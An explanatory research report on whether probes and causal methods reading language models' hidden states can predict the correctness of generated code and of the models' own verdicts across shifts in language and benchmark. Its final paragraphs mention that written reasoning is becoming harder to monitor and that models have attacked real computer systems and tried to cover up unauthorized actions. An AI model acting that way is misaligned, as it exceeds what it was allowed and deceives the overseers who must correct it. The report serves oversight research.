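In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) ran this kind of experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, two models with public weights. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, then reread each program and answered Yes or No when asked whether it was correct. The researchers ran tests on the programs only to label them as correct or incorrect.

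They tried to predict whether the program passes its tests and whether the model's verdict on the program is right. When a model rejects a broken program, for example, its verdict is right even though the program fails. The second prediction is closer to what a user with no check needs, since that user has only the model's verdict and wants to know when to believe it. The models' verdicts were not very good. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of passing programs accepted and the share of failing programs rejected, was between 57% and 74%, where guessing gives 50%.

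There were two kinds of distribution shift. In one, the predictor moved between LiveCodeBench's algorithmic puzzles and BigCodeBench's practical tasks. In the other, it moved between Python, C++ and Java versions of the same collection of LiveCodeBench problems, with no problem in both the training and the test data. Campos and colleagues chose layers using only the original domain. They compared six predictors:

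| Predictor | What it uses | Needs labeled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The probability of the model's Yes or No | No |
| EigenScore | How widely the hidden states of several programs for one problem are spread | No |
| Probe | The hidden state just before the verdict | Yes |
| LAT | The direction along which the states of passing and failing programs differ most | Yes |
| Counterfactual simulation | The effect of copying part of the hidden state into other runs | Yes |
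| Value probe | The same part of the hidden state, read directly | Yes |

Only confidence is an output-only method, so it is the baseline for the other five.

### Finding the verdict by swapping it

The last two predictors come from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They assume that a model that is consistently right on a task must have a systematic method for it and will keep using that method on new examples. A predictor that tracks the variables in this method should then stay accurate when the input distribution shifts, more so than one that picks up anything correlated with success.

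Campos and colleagues explain how to find such a variable by comparing it to debugging. Suppose the model were this program:

```
def judge(problem, program):
    length = len(program)
    correct = assess(problem, program)
    return "Yes" if correct else "No"
```

Suppose we run the function on a broken program and pause before the last line, when `correct` is false. We then copy in the value of `correct` from a run on a working program and continue. The function now returns "Yes", so `correct` controls the answer. Copying in `length` instead would not change the answer.

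A language model has no named variables, and whatever corresponds to `correct` may be spread over many of the numbers in a hidden state. A method called distributed alignment search therefore learns where to look. It finds six directions, the columns of a matrix R, and copies only the part of the state that lies along them:

h′ = h₁ + RRᵀ(h₂ − h₁)

Here h₁ is the hidden state of the run that receives the copy, and h₂ is the hidden state of the run that supplies it. If states had only two numbers and R pointed along the first axis, h₁ = (2, 5) and h₂ = (−3, 1) would give h′ = (−3, 5). Training adjusts R until the receiving run gives the same verdict as the supplying run. Training uses only programs the model judged correctly.

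Counterfactual simulation copies this part of a new program's state into 16 stored runs and measures how consistently those runs then produce the new program's verdict. The value probe estimates the probability of a Yes from the six coordinates, without copying anything, and its score is the distance of that probability from one half. Both methods treat a clear internal verdict as a sign that the verdict is right. They use wrong verdicts only to choose the layer, while an ordinary probe trains on both right and wrong ones.

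### Verdicts in a new programming language

The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the verdict is right. The figures for a new language are averages over the six ways of training on one language and testing on another.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
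| Probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the three trained methods scored about the same before the language changed, but the ordinary probe's score then fell about three times as much as those of the two causal methods. The value probe beat the best non-causal method by 0.042 on average (95% interval ±0.021) and was ahead in all three random splits of the problems. For gpt-oss, the scores of all the trained methods fell by between 0.07 and 0.12, and no causal method was significantly better than the best non-causal one.

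Suppose that 300 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, roughly the rate that the study's figures imply for Qwen3-Coder, and that the user trusts the half with the highest scores and tests the rest. If scores follow normal distributions, as in the earlier calculation for Di Cicco's probe, the trusted half contains about 107 wrong verdicts when the user relies on confidence, 100 with the ordinary probe and 81 with the value probe, compared with 150 if the half is chosen at random. Using the model's internals therefore reduces the number of errors, but even with the value probe, about one in six trusted verdicts is wrong.

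The value probe's advantage depends on which six directions it uses, not just on having fewer dimensions. When Campos and colleagues trained it on six random directions, its AUROC in a new language was between 0.48 and 0.61, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned ones. Once R is known, the copying is unnecessary, since reading the six coordinates worked as well as counterfactual simulation and avoided 16 extra model runs per program.

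### Control without useful prediction

In gpt-oss, the directions that controlled the verdict most reliably were worse for prediction. In two earlier layers, copying produced the intended verdict only 54–64% of the time, but the value probe reached an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.68 in a new language. In later layers, copying worked 91–95% of the time, but the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.58, no better than with random directions. Qwen3-Coder had layers that were good for both control and prediction.

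This makes sense if a direction can encode the model's answer without any sign of doubt. Near the end of the network, the state may contain an equally firm Yes for a wrong program and a right one. A successful intervention shows that the direction controls the answer, but not whether the answer is correct, so it can't replace the hidden-check test.

### Verdicts on a new benchmark

The predictors transferred less well between benchmarks. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the three trained methods scored between 0.45 and 0.49 when moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, slightly worse than guessing, while confidence scored 0.55. In the other direction, the ordinary probe scored 0.52, the value probe 0.70 and confidence 0.67. For gpt-oss, every method scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in both directions.

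The collapse may have occurred because a Yes from Qwen3-Coder was less reliable on BigCodeBench than on LiveCodeBench. Judging from the study's figures for one of the splits, a Yes was right about 76% of the time on LiveCodeBench but only about 46% of the time on BigCodeBench, where the model accepted 72% of the programs and only 40% passed. A No was right about 74% of the time on both. A predictor trained on LiveCodeBench could easily learn to treat a clear Yes as reliable, which it isn't on BigCodeBench.

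A user without BigCodeBench's tests would have had no warning, because the predictor would have kept producing scores. The change was fairly small, from one set of Python tasks to another.

### Recognizing the problem instead of the program

Predictions of whether the program itself is correct held up better. In a new language, the pooled AUROC, which compares programs for all problems together, was between 0.67 and 0.81. The within-problem AUROC, which compares only programs for the same problem, was much lower:

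| Predicting whether a program is correct | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All five methods that score single programs, both models, new language | 0.67–0.81 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Probe on Qwen3-Coder at the end of the program, same language | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| Probe on Qwen3-Coder before it starts the program, same language | 0.891 | 0.514 |

The last row shows how far a pooled score can mislead. Like Di Cicco's, this probe reads a state that is the same for every attempt at a problem, so its within-problem score should be 0.5. The extra 0.014 is presumably numerical noise. Yet its pooled score nearly matches that of a probe that reads the finished program. This second probe can recognize problems that Qwen3-Coder usually gets right, but given a right and a wrong program for the same problem, it picks the right one only 62% of the time.

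A method can get a high pooled score just by recognizing which problems are hard, as in the earlier calculation with easy, medium and hard problems. The causal methods' advantage on verdicts also comes from recognizing difficulty. In a new language, all three trained methods for Qwen3-Coder had a within-problem AUROC of about 0.62, so the value probe was ahead only because it was better at recognizing problems on which the model's judgment is poor. This helps decide which problems need expensive testing. A user deciding which of two answers to the same medical question to believe would instead need a method that can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

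gpt-oss did carry more information about individual programs. A probe at the end of the program had a within-problem AUROC of 0.78 in the same language, but this fell to 0.62 in a new one.

### How much was left after the shift

Confidence is a stronger baseline for the program than for the verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, its score barely changed in a new language, going from 0.759 to 0.755. LAT and the two causal methods still scored about 0.05 higher than confidence there, but the ordinary probe's lead was no longer significant. For gpt-oss, no trained method was significantly better than confidence.

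The lead of 0.05 disappeared when predictors of program correctness were moved between benchmarks. The predictors transferred in both directions, but the best trained method was never more than 0.01 ahead of confidence for either model. Campos and colleagues report that repeating a run on another machine can change a result by up to 0.02. A user who moved to a new benchmark could therefore have done about as well without training anything, by asking the model for a Yes or No and reading off the probability.

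Output-only methods can also use more computation. When gpt-oss reasoned before judging, the AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.68 to 0.73 on a sample of 498 programs. The best trained method scored 0.71 for gpt-oss in a new language, so reasoning seems to do at least as well there, although the samples differ. Reasoning uses about 1,100 tokens per program, while a probe takes almost no computation.

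EigenScore needs no labels from any domain, so it would suit tasks without a check especially well. The method is based on the idea that a model that can solve a problem will solve it in similar ways each time. When EigenScore was used to predict whether at least half of a problem's programs pass, its AUROC for Qwen3-Coder was 0.66 on BigCodeBench and 0.50 on LiveCodeBench. For gpt-oss, it was 0.52 on BigCodeBench and 0.66 on LiveCodeBench. Confidence was never significantly worse than EigenScore.

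### Settings that only the new domain can supply

The robustness study by Ribeiro and colleagues, from August 2026, measured how much less accurate a correctness direction is when it is built from other data. The task was again to pick the one correct program out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The other data came from MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python problems, and from a set of tasks written entirely by a language model. The figures are averages over four models and many ways of building the direction.

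| Source of the direction | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+ | 35% | 43% |
| Tasks written by a language model | 22% | 42% |

The loss is smaller on HumanEval, perhaps because its problems, like those in MBPP+, are short and self-contained. On BigCodeBench, the direction from the artificial tasks was no better than guessing.

Part of this loss comes from choosing the wrong layer. With the construction method that worked best in general, a direction built from MBPP+ was right on 35% of BigCodeBench tasks when the researchers chose the layer using MBPP+, and on 49% when they used a layer suited to BigCodeBench. The hidden states therefore contained more information than the predictor used, but finding the better layer requires labels from BigCodeBench, which a user without a check doesn't have.

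The best choice of tokens doesn't carry over between benchmarks either. With one common way of building the direction, averaging the hidden states over the whole program gave 71–77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48–54% for the last token. On HumanEval, the last token gave 65–75% and averaging gave 50–64%. The best token also depends on the model. When Vu and colleagues moved probes from one set of Python problems to another, the last token of the answer worked best for two models and the last token of the code worked best for a third.

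The most worrying result for transfer to unchecked tasks occurred within a single subject, programming. The directions that Ribeiro and colleagues fitted to BigCodeBench programs with a planted bug were 83.3% accurate on new pairs of that kind, but only 19.6% accurate in choosing among the benchmark's original four candidates, or 36.8% with the best layer. A predictor can therefore fail because the mistakes are of a different kind, much as one of the shortcut detectors failed on an unfamiliar kind of shortcut. This matters for tasks such as legal advice, where bad answers differ from good ones by more than a small edit.

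### From arithmetic to other reasoning

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a correctness predictor trained on mathematics or code works on open-ended tasks. The nearest evidence is *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which tested how well probes transfer among 25 reasoning tasks. The probes classified hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning as "recovering" or "failed", in the study's terms. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on one task did better than chance on another in 587 of 600 combinations.

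The scores were mostly modest. For Llama, probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 when transferred between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. Transfer among logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic tasks ranged from 0.62 to 0.75. Probes trained on arithmetic, the easiest of these types to check, transferred worst, scoring between 0.55 and 0.60 on the other types. The study suggests that arithmetic takes several steps of computation, so its successful states may have a structure that other tasks lack.

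This is evidence that models have some signal of success that is shared across subjects, but that the signal from mathematics is weak in other subjects. All the tasks still had right answers, which were needed to label the failed states.

### When the success rate changes too

A predictor trained on checkable tasks also learns how often the model succeeds on them, and that rate may be different on tasks that can't be checked. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

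Their first evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). It gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original papers' authors graded the results and clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. The study covers only two cases, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such evaluations as models improve.

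*REE* (Xuan, 2026) reports much better results on 100 research problems from 23 fields. Agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working solution. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. Each problem comes with a score, although the benchmark describes them as open-ended. The agents' best solutions mostly adapted or combined established methods, which is a good strategy when a score shows which combination works. The two studies are compatible if the agents lack a way to judge their own progress when nothing measures it.

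The size of a gap in success rates between domains matters for any predictor because it changes the chance of success that a given score implies. Suppose a score implies a 90% chance of success in a domain where the model succeeds 80% of the time. The score raises the odds of success from 4 to 9, multiplying them by 2.25. If it separates successes from failures equally well in a domain where the model succeeds only 20% of the time, the same score raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.56, which is a 36% chance. A user who knew the new domain's success rate could correct for this, but measuring that rate requires a way to check the model's answers there.

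### Why a hidden check is still a check

A hidden-check test can refute the hope that a predictor will work on tasks with no check. The collapse in the verdict predictors' performance between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench is a good reason not to trust them on legal advice. A success is harder to interpret, because it shows only that a predictor still worked after one particular move between two domains that both have checks.

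Testing a predictor in more domains would help only up to a point. If it passed in 20 new domains out of 20, the share of domains in which it fails could still be as high as 14%, by the same reasoning as for a model that shows no failures in 20 runs. That limit applies only to domains chosen in the same way as the 20, which can't include tasks that nobody can check. Those tasks differ from the others in ways that could matter. For example, developers can reward a model for being right only when they can tell whether it is, so the model may have a clear internal signal of success on programs but no similar signal for business plans.

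The label may also change its meaning. A program is "correct" if it passes its tests, but legal advice can be accurate and still leave out the one point the client needed. Evaluators can ask experts for labels. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open scientific problems, compares an automated grader with experts by treating the experts' criticisms as correct. It measures what share of those criticisms the grader's rubrics cover, and how often the grader agrees with the expert on the ones they cover. A predictor that passes a test with such labels can predict what experts would say, which is useful, but if the experts all miss the same kind of error, the predictor may miss it too.

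Some tasks, such as forecasting or predicting whether a patient will recover, can be checked only later, when the outcome is known. Even a few dozen outcomes could show that a predictor is no better than guessing, and they might help to choose a layer or correct the success rate. Campos and colleagues propose studying whether a few labels from the new setting are enough to adapt a predictor.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks but now favors work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes using hidden states to detect misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behavior.

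Output-only methods for judging reliability may be getting worse. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a task has no check, reading the written reasoning is often the best output-only method available. If that reasoning becomes less informative, hidden states become more useful by comparison, even if the tools for reading them don't improve.

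Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. According to Lindsey, investigators of such incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking" or which parts of the context influenced its decision. No check can confirm an account of what a model was thinking, but investigators can test whether a particular instruction led to the behavior by removing it, running the model again and counting how often the behavior still occurs.
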